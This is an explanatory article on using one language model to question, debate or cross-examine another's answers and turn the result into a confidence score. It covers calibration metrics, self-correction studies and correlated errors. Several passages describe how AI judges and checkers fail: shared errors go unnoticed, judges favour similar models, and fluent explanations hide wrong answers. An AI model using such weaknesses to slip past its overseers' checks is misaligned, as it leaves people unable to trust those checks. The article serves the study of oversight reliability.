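# Using one language model to challenge another's output and estimate confidence in it

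## What the check is and what a confidence score must do

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One family of checks uses a second model, or a second copy of the first, to question an answer or argue against it. The result can then be converted into a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers study these checks under several names. In cross-examination, one model asks another follow-up questions and looks for contradictions. Debate was first proposed as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Other names include critique, self-verification and uncertainty estimation.

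An example from software repair shows most parts of the check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) set coding agents (language models that can read and edit files and run commands) to work on 100 repair tasks, then asked other copies of the same models how likely each patch was to succeed. One task concerned an identifier missing from search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line, which put the missing field on the list of fields to fetch, but it failed. A copy that simply reviewed the patch gave it an 85% chance of success. Another copy, told to look for bugs, followed the data further and gave it 25%, reporting that a later function would still leave the field out of the output.

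The upstream model is the one that wrote the patch. The challenger is the copy that looked for bugs, its remark about the later function is the challenge, and 25% is the confidence score. A judge reads the exchange and gives the verdict or the confidence score; here the challenger was also the judge. Nobody defended the patch. This single case is weak evidence, since the same paper opens with a patch that the bug-hunting copy scored at 85% and that also failed.

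In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate between models on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, both get a round of rebuttal, and a separate, weaker model judges the solution right or wrong. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the share of right solutions it rejected roughly unchanged. The other two pairings showed no benefit. The rebuttals made little difference in the three pairings where the critic helped, as judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems.

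A challenge can be used to correct an answer or to score it. Correction happens when the upstream model revises whatever the challenger rejects, or when the system substitutes another answer. A score leaves the answer unchanged but gives whoever uses the answer some idea how far to trust it. The 25% score in the OpenLibrary case was useful even though it corrected nothing. A method can fail at one of these uses and succeed at the other, and the measures of a good score help explain how.

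### Calibration and discrimination

Three hypothetical methods score the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. Method A gives every answer 0.6. Method B gives 0.8 to five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which are right. Method C gives 0.95 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one.

| Method | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AUARC (higher is better) |
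|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| C: 0.95 or 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Scores are calibrated when they match observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores depart from this. It is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. A and B have no gaps. C's six answers at 0.95 are all right and its four at 0.90 are all wrong, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. Putting all ten of C's answers in one group lowers its ECE to 0.33, though no score has changed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of grouping can even change which method ranks best.

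Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under B the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A's AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, uses the same ordering. It is calculated by discarding the lowest-scored answers one at a time and averaging the accuracy of those left at each step. Under A the accuracy stays at 0.6 on average, no matter how many answers are discarded. Under C the four wrong answers are discarded first, which gives an AUARC of 0.89, the highest possible for these ten answers.

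The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Lin and colleagues explain, it splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, and resolution is the credit for separating answers of different accuracy. The last term is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, the share of answers that were right before any check. Here it is 0.24 for all three methods. A has zero for the other two terms, so it scores 0.24. B has a resolution of 0.04 and no reliability penalty, so it scores 0.20. C ranks the answers perfectly and has the largest possible resolution, 0.24, but its reliability penalty of 0.33 gives it a score of 0.33, which is worse than A's score for giving every answer the same confidence.

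A is therefore calibrated but useless for ranking, while C ranks well but is miscalibrated. A's fault is more serious because rescaling can't fix it. Someone with a batch of past answers whose correctness is known can fix C's scores by moving 0.95 up to 1 and 0.90 down to 0. Real scores often have a much milder form of C's fault. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three prompting methods tested. Their confidence was somewhat useful for ranking, but useless as a probability without recalibration.

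These measures also show that a method can improve confidence scores without improving answers, and the reverse. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of models answer a question, read each other's reasoning once and answer again. They then combined the confidences from before and after into one score for the system. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one of their methods lowered weighted F1 (a measure of accuracy) by a negligible 0.12 points against the better single model but raised AUARC by 10.99 points. Judging the method by accuracy alone would have missed that gain. Plain debate on the same questions lowered F1 by 4.82 points and AUARC by 1.60. On VAST, a test of whether a text is for or against something, a weighted vote raised F1 by 0.42 points but lowered AUARC by 2.52.

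### The estimators a challenge has to beat

In software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. There are four standard ways to get a confidence score from the upstream model alone, and a challenger is worth paying for only if it improves on them.

The oldest method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, and the average of these probabilities over the answer, usually of their logarithms, can serve as a confidence score. The score is an average because the total falls as an answer gets longer. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability between them, so the score for each can understate the model's confidence in their shared meaning. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold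 token probabilities.

Stated confidence avoids that last obstacle, because the user just asks the model for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer and a probability. Guessing at random and claiming 25% every time would earn an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, but five of the fifteen did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367. The questions were hard, and a quarter of them were unanswerable by design. The five models' failure to beat guessing is much harder to dismiss than another finding the paper stresses, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, because the top two scores tie to three decimal places.

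*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a third estimator, P(True). The model first answers a question. In a new prompt, it is shown the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer", and asked whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples corrected much of the miscalibration but improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though more on short answers than on code or long mathematical solutions. The models dated from 2022 and had at most 52 billion parameters, so the method is more relevant now than the specific numbers.

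The fourth estimator puts the same question to a model repeatedly, say ten times, and measures how similar the answers are in meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will therefore look certain. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by using answers from other models. In the 5% of cases where a model agreed with itself most, other models disagreed with it significantly more when it was wrong than when it was right. This difference shrank as the model's own answers grew more varied. Two samples from each of five models also gave a better ranking than ten from one model. The main tests used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the gain was clearest on questions with one correct answer. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying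 overconfident large language models*, that the simplest way to get a good comparison group was to use models trained by different companies.

Those other models answer the same question without reading the answer under test. A challenger reads that answer and can name a particular fault for a judge to check, such as the function that drops the field. A challenge might add this information to all four estimators. But it can also lower every score by the same amount, which looks like progress when the upstream model is overconfident.

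Kaddour and colleagues tested this. With GPT-5.2-Codex, bug hunting lowered the score by 0.11 on patches that worked and by 0.12 on patches that failed. ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed outcomes, brought the ordinary reviewer's ECE down to 0.01 without any challenge. But those scores rank patches so poorly that rescaling must put almost all of them near the base rate, as method A does. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a more hopeful result. Its scores fell by 0.16 on failing patches and 0.08 on working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.57. With 100 tasks, neither contrast was statistically significant.

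### From a verdict to a probability

Many challengers return only "accept" or "reject". To convert that verdict into a probability that the answer is right, you need three quantities: the base rate of right answers, the share of wrong answers that the challenger rejects, and the share of right answers that it rejects.

Suppose an upstream model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the challenger rejects 75% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then rejects 225 wrong answers and 70 right ones, and accepts 75 wrong answers and 630 right ones. Of the 705 accepted answers, 89.4% are right, and of the 295 rejected answers, 23.7% are right. These percentages are the calibrated confidence scores for the two verdicts.

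Suppose the same challenger checks a better upstream model, one whose answers are right 95% of the time. Of 2,000 answers, 1,900 are right and 100 are wrong. The challenger's error rates haven't changed, so it rejects 190 of the right answers and 75 of the wrong ones, and a rejected answer is now right 71.7% of the time. A rejection that used to mean an answer was probably wrong now means it is probably right, though less likely to be right than the rest.

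| Base rate | Right, if accepted | Right, if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 66.0% | 6.7% |
| 70% | 89.4% | 23.7% |
| 95% | 98.6% | 71.7% |

The first row uses GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on the software tasks above. At that rate, even among accepted patches, a third would fail.

The calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.25 = 3.6, and rejection multiplies them by 0.10/0.75, about 0.13. At a base rate of 70%, the odds start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. Acceptance raises them to 8.4, which is 89.4% again. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), each verdict adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the base rate sets only the starting point.

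This challenger's AUROC is 0.825 at every base rate, because AUROC depends only on the two rejection rates. But if the scores 0.894 and 0.237 are carried over from the first batch of answers, where 70% are correct, to the second, where 95% are, ECE rises from zero to 0.14. The base rate also changes how accurate replacements must be. At 70%, replacing every rejected answer raises accuracy if more than 23.7% of the replacements are correct. At 95%, that threshold rises to 71.7%, and discarding every rejected answer would remove 190 correct answers and 75 wrong ones.

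The analysis so far assumes that the two rejection rates stay fixed as the upstream model improves, which favors the challenger. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A challenger that catches 75% of a weak model's errors will probably catch a smaller share of a strong model's, so both rates and the base rate need to be measured again whenever the upstream model changes.

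## Whether a model can recognise errors, its own or another model's

A rejection is evidence of an error only if the challenger rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. The simplest challenger to set up is the upstream model itself. Researchers usually test it by having it review its answers, letting it revise them, and measuring whether accuracy improves. A confidence score requires the model only to notice that an answer is wrong, but this test also requires it to find a better one.

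### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran some of the experiments and found that the gains depended on an answer key. They used GSM8K (grade-school math problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (trivia questions that each require several facts). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again given the review, for up to two rounds. In the original experiments, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues removed the key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

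| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised, with key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test (100 for HotpotQA), so some of its drops in accuracy amount to a handful of questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA covers 1,221 questions and isn't noise. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look relevant to the question, so that a request to review pushes the model toward one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. On GSM8K, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer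 and explain. None of the three wordings they tried on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo improved on the accuracy of the first answers.

GPT-4 also had little room to improve on GSM8K, with 9 of its 200 answers wrong and 191 right. Revision could raise its accuracy only if it fixed wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature up to May 2024, identifies other studies that gave the model a worse prompt for its first answer than for its revision. In work on removing harmful content, for example, the model was told to avoid harm only at the revision step. Self-Refine, a well-known method, used faulty instructions or examples for the first answer and proper ones for the revision. Huang and colleagues had measured the effect on a task of writing text that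 includes a given list of words. With Self-Refine's prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, outside a few unusually suitable tasks, no major study had shown under fair conditions that a model could correct itself using feedback it was prompted to give on its own answer. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name as a separate, easier question. They also found wide agreement that models can repair an answer once they have reliable feedback. Models were weaker at judging the answer, and a confidence score depends on that judgement.

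### When checking is easier than answering

Much of the early optimism rested on an idea from computational complexity. For many problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly even though finding one may take a long search. For example, a program can check whether a coloring of a network gives linked points different colors by going through the links once. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this helps a language model. If a model answers by something closer to retrieval than calculation, it doesn't benefit from the fact that a short checking procedure exists.

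They tested GPT-4 on puzzles where a program can check every verdict. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised. The last three columns below are calculated from their published counts.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | AUROC | Right before the check | Right, if accepted |
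|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 25.1% | 71.8% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 0.49 | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 0.83 | 31.0% | 67.2% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 0.51 | 20.6% | 60.0% |

Graph coloring is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check, yet GPT-4 judged only 72.4% of colorings correctly, when rejecting every one would have scored 76.4%. In Mystery Blocksworld it accepted only 5 of 500 plans. The Blocksworld row needs some caution, because Stechly and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8% but the published error counts imply 82.4%.

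The difference between the last two columns is one measure of how much checking adds to answering. It is 47 points for Game of 24 and minus 7 for graph coloring. But it depends on the base rate. A quarter of the expressions in the Game of 24 checking test were right, while GPT-4 solved only 5% of the puzzles it attempted. At a base rate of 5%, with the same two error rates, only 29% of the answers it accepted would be right. So it isn't surprising that a loop of answering, critiquing and answering again solved 3 puzzles out of 100 instead of 5. The loop also lowered accuracy on graph coloring from 16% to 2% and on Mystery Blocksworld from 4% to 0%. Accuracy improved only on Blocksworld, from 40% to 55%.

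Kamoi and colleagues count Game of 24 among the tasks where self-correction should work, since it is easy to check whether an expression equals 24. GPT-4 still made errors on this check, which a calculator could do. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated 24 and rejected the answer anyway.

Stechly and colleagues also had a program check GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-4 itself. On graph coloring, GPT-4 reached 34% accuracy when the program listed every error after each attempt. It reached 40% when it got no information about its errors and retried the same prompt, up to 15 times, until an answer passed. In that setting, a reliable verdict helped far more than a detailed critique.

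### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Accuracy after a review mixes two behaviors that can pull in opposite directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separated them with a short formula:

accuracy after = a × CL + (1 − a) × CS

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, CL (confidence level) is the share of right answers that stay right after the review, and CS (critique score) is the share of wrong answers that become right. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B started at 71.0%, kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, kept 96.8% and fixed 23.9%, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. Most models' accuracy changed little. Seven of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K fixed fewer than a fifth of their wrong answers.

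These results are more favourable to self-correction than those of Huang and colleagues, probably partly because of the prompt. By default, Yang and colleagues asked the model the question again without asking it to find fault. When they did ask Llama-3-8B to find fault, its average CS over three tests rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its CL fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that stressed confidence instead lowered CS to 14.6% and raised CL to 96.2%.

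The reported BoolQ figures allow a direct check of whether the fault-finding prompt made the model any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wrong answer to a yes-no question becomes right whenever it changes. In the results below, a changed answer counts as a rejection.

| Llama-3-8B on BoolQ | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | AUROC | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
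| Asked again | 14.0% | 29.8% | 0.58 | 64.8% |
| Told to find fault | 45.4% | 62.3% | 0.58 | 57.5% |

First answers were 62.3% accurate. The critical prompt made the model reject far more answers, both correct and incorrect, without changing the AUROC. Using it to correct answers made them less accurate, and as a confidence score it performed about the same as asking again. Having GPT-5.2-Codex look for bugs had a similar effect in the software tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

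Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CS treats a wrong answer the same whether it stays wrong because the model sticks to it or because the question is beyond the model. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly doubting an answer it can't fix, although its doubt would be useful in a score.

### Newer models

All of that evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models, often called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer and can check for errors as they go. A later review might therefore be more skilled, or it might find fewer errors because the model has already corrected some.

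The most recent evidence comes from the same software tests, where each ordinary reviewer was a copy of the model that wrote the patch. These reviewers ranked patches barely better than chance, although all three models were far stronger than GPT-4. The set was small, and the patches were harder to judge than grade-school math.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared base models with models given further training, including training for reasoning. Self-checking did not always help. Models often favored solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and reasoning training could make this bias worse. Stronger models were less effective at checking their own solutions but more effective at checking those from other model families.

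Stronger models may correct a smaller share of their own errors because the errors they still make are harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. The GSM8K figures from Yang and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B was 95.7% accurate at first and fixed 7.5% of its errors, but Llama-3-70B was 90.7% accurate and fixed 48.1%, the highest share of any model on that test. A model's family seems to affect its correction rate at least as much as its strength does.

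A strong model's errors may also be hard for another model to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small models from different companies judge answers from seven models, on five sets of questions, after reading the explanations that came with the answers. They scored each of the seven by how often the judges reached the right verdict on its answers. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and within each group, equal weight to items the judges had got right and items they had got wrong without the explanation. If a judge accepts everything, the score is therefore 0.5, however accurate the model being judged is. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mostly because the judges accepted more of their wrong answers.

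Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu 3.1 8B through its training, looking at wrong GSM8K answers that the judges had accepted when they saw no explanation. When shown the model's explanation, the judges caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between responses and 60.2% afterwards. They suggest that more fluent explanations hide the clues a judge would use. The decline could also be partly because the questions the model still got wrong were harder, since the equal weighting controls for difficulty only coarsely. Larger judges might have caught more of the errors.

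*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. The poor results of 2023 and 2024 may therefore be due more to prompting models without this training than to any fixed limit on self-checking.

### What a second model adds

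A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published multiple-choice results to measure how often models make the same ones. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In another collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

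Switching to another company's model reduced the overlap in errors only modestly. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the smaller collection, and 6.6 points more often in the larger one. In the smaller collection, accuracy had a bigger effect than company, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points if either model was one standard deviation more accurate. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

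Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Either way, a user relying on the check won't be alerted to the first model's mistake, because the second model marks it as correct.

Shared errors can greatly increase the number of wrong answers a challenger accepts. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 800 right. The challenger accepts the other model's answer if it matches its own. If their errors are independent, both models will be wrong on 40 questions and will pick the same wrong option on about 13 of them, so the challenger will accept about 13 wrong answers. If instead they pick the same wrong option on 100 questions, and each model's other 100 errors fall where the other is right, the challenger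 will accept 100 wrong answers.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Right answers rejected | 160 of 800 | 100 of 800 |
| Right, if accepted | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Right, if rejected | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's acceptance multiplies those odds by 12, to 48 to 1, which is a confidence of about 0.98. But if half the errors are shared, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.75, to 7 to 1, and a person who assumed independence would report 0.98 confidence in accepted answers when only 87.5% of them were right.

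Adding another challenger can make agreement less reliable. Suppose a third model, also 80% accurate, shares the same 100 errors and makes its other 100 on questions that both of the others got right. All three models agree on 600 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so unanimous answers are right 85.7% of the time, less often than when two models agreed. Assuming that the models' errors were independent would give 99.8%.

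The share of one half is only an illustration. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found applies to questions both models missed, and it doesn't say how often their errors fall on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that captures both:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

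Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. In the worked example, it is 0.653, with 0.64 from agreeing on the right option and 0.013 from agreeing on a wrong one. The two models actually agree on 800 of the 1,000 questions, so their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Independent models score zero. If a model's probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses them instead of its single choice. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models and found that similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

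In one study of whether similarity affects judging, nine models marked free-text answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, with no answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. The link held after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65, and tended to be weaker for larger judges. This is only a correlation, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its other abilities.

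Replacing the upstream model with a close relative as judge reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This method is stricter than most real checks, because matching answers can't catch an error the judge would have made itself, though a challenger that reads the reasoning might.

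These findings are hard to reconcile completely with *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found that stronger models were better at checking other families' work. Both can be true if a stronger challenger catches more errors overall, but the errors it misses are increasingly ones that both models make. That study measured checking directly and found that cross-family checks often helped more than self-checks or checks within a family. For now, a strong challenger from a different family looks like the best default, provided the user measures its two rejection rates instead of assuming independence.

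### One model in opposing roles

Running a second model costs money and may not be possible for someone with a single model on their own hardware. A common alternative is to tell one copy of a model to defend the answer and another copy to attack it. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tests this with VerifyAgent, a system that checks research hypotheses against published abstracts. VerifyAgent uses the same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, in three roles: an Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for problems, and an Arbitrator marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown.

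Eze ran the system on 40 hypotheses and compared it with a debate in which the Skeptic and the Advocate had identical prompt structures. He measured how similar the two roles' claims were by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Average similarity was 0.852 with opposing instructions and 0.918 without them, a highly significant difference. With opposing instructions, 22.0% of claims ended up contested, compared with 15.4% without them.

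The first result, an average similarity of almost exactly 0.85, is partly due to VerifyAgent's design, because whenever similarity exceeds 0.85 it prompts both roles again and forbids each from repeating the other's claims. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic more than stance, so a claim and its denial can have similar embeddings. The rise in contested claims is harder to dismiss, but a single critic with no debate contested 20.1%, so most of the rise appears without debate.

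The experiment had no correct verdicts to compare against, so it could not show whether the skeptic was right to contest those claims. A skeptic that challenged good and bad claims alike would also raise the contested share, as the fault-finding prompt did on BoolQ. The closest measure of quality was an automatic audit of the evidence attached to supported claims. It flagged 21.7% as unsupported for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic, a difference well within chance (p = 0.61). The experiment also tested little back-and-forth. The system stopped after one round in 36 of the 40 runs because the test setup answered every clarifying question by saying there was no further context.

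Eze describes debate between copies of one model as "self-critique with theatrics" and notes that he did not test a panel of different models. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested such panels on logic puzzles with known solutions. The strength of the models and the diversity of the team had the most effect on whether debate succeeded. Changing the order of discussion or letting the models see each other's confidence made little difference, and pressure from a majority tended to stop individual models from correcting an error.

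## Cross-examining the answer for contradictions

A challenger that doesn't know the right answer may still expose a wrong one by getting the upstream model to contradict itself. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea, borrowed from the cross-examination of witnesses in court, to check a model's answers. Its challenger, called the examiner, questions the upstream model and then judges the answer.

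### How an examination runs

The upstream model first restates its answer as a claim. The examiner writes questions about the claim, and the upstream model answers them. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before it rules the claim "correct" or "incorrect". A claim that gets neither verdict counts as rejected. An examination takes six or seven questions on average.

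In the paper's main example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and whether any other gods are. The upstream model replied that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner ruled the claim incorrect.

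Most of the benefit came from the first question, which only repeated the original one. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found a paraphrase of the original question in about 60% of them. Other questions checked things that must be true if the claim is true. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, one asked whether he is known for directing any movies. Such questions appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT's verdict was correct.

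### When a false claim meets no contradiction

The method assumes that a false claim will contradict something else the upstream model generates. Cohen and colleagues tested this indirectly by prompting models to give deliberately wrong answers, such as "Apple developed Windows." A model that can answer the question correctly should contradict such a claim when the examiner asks about it. On trivia questions, ChatGPT rejected 98.6% of its deliberate errors, compared with 80.8% of its ordinary ones. Deliberate errors were easier to catch in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

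Ordinary errors are harder to catch because the upstream model may make other false claims that support the original one. In the 96 examinations, it gave at least one wrong reply in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about half of the cases where the examiner caught one.

One accepted claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). Under questioning, ChatGPT said that an octahedron has eight faces, twelve edges and eight vertices, and a second copy of ChatGPT judged the claim correct. But those numbers are inconsistent, because in any convex solid the vertices minus the edges plus the faces must equal 2, and here they come to 4. Detecting the contradiction required applying this rule. Detection is even harder when the models' errors are correlated, because an examiner that makes the same error is likely to accept a reply that confirms the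 claim.

Examiners also reject correct claims. The researchers had counted the claim that Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing" as correct, but ChatGPT rejected it because the replies named two co-writers.

### Results in 2023

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA (facts with a blank to fill in), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (questions from real users) and PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects). GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own answers, and ChatGPT also examined those of LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model. The researchers checked every claim that automatic matching had marked wrong by hand and removed the ambiguous ones.

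In the GPT-3 results below, the first number in each cell is the share of wrong claims caught, and the second is precision, the share of rejected claims that were wrong.

| GPT-3 (caught / precision, %) | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked "are you sure?" | 17.9 / 74.8 | 19.8 / 80.3 | 20.7 / 74.9 | 22.7 / 74.6 |
| Allowed to answer "I don't know" | 42.1 / 43.0 | 45.7 / 47.9 | 45.3 / 60.9 | 37.6 / 52.1 |
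| Token probabilities | 85.8 / 38.6 | 84.4 / 39.6 | 72.7 / 56.2 | 69.7 / 60.8 |
| One examination | 69.9 / 78.8 | 64.6 / 81.6 | 66.6 / 70.5 | 69.1 / 75.5 |
| One examination, no follow-ups | 71.1 / 76.4 | 64.8 / 78.7 | 70.1 / 66.6 | 65.8 / 70.9 |
| Majority of three examinations | 77.9 / 80.7 | 72.1 / 83.1 | 76.8 / 79.3 | 71.4 / 82.2 |

The paper's main result is that cross-examination catches over 70% of wrong claims with precision above 80%. The majority verdict of three examinations meets both thresholds in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and question sets, and misses by less than a percentage point in the other, GPT-3 on Natural Questions. A single examination caught under 70% of wrong claims in six of the eight combinations with GPT-3 or LLaMA-7B as the upstream model.

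Precision can also be high even when the examiner rejects many correct claims. The best precision in the study, 88.3%, was for LLaMA-7B on PopQA, where only 24.9% of the claims were correct. Rejecting every claim would have given a precision of 75.1%. The published figures imply that the examiner rejected about 31% of the correct claims in that test.

Removing follow-up questions from a single examination lowered F1 (which combines the two numbers in the table) by 0.2 to 3.9 points across the eight combinations with GPT-3 or LLaMA-7B. Cohen and colleagues report that follow-ups matter a great deal, but they compare one examination without follow-ups to a majority of three with them. On Natural Questions, GPT-3's F1 was 78.0 for the majority of three, 68.5 for a single examination with follow-ups, and 68.3 for one without. For GPT-3, follow-ups mainly raised precision, and on three of the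 four question sets the examiner caught slightly more wrong claims without them.

### From verdicts to a score

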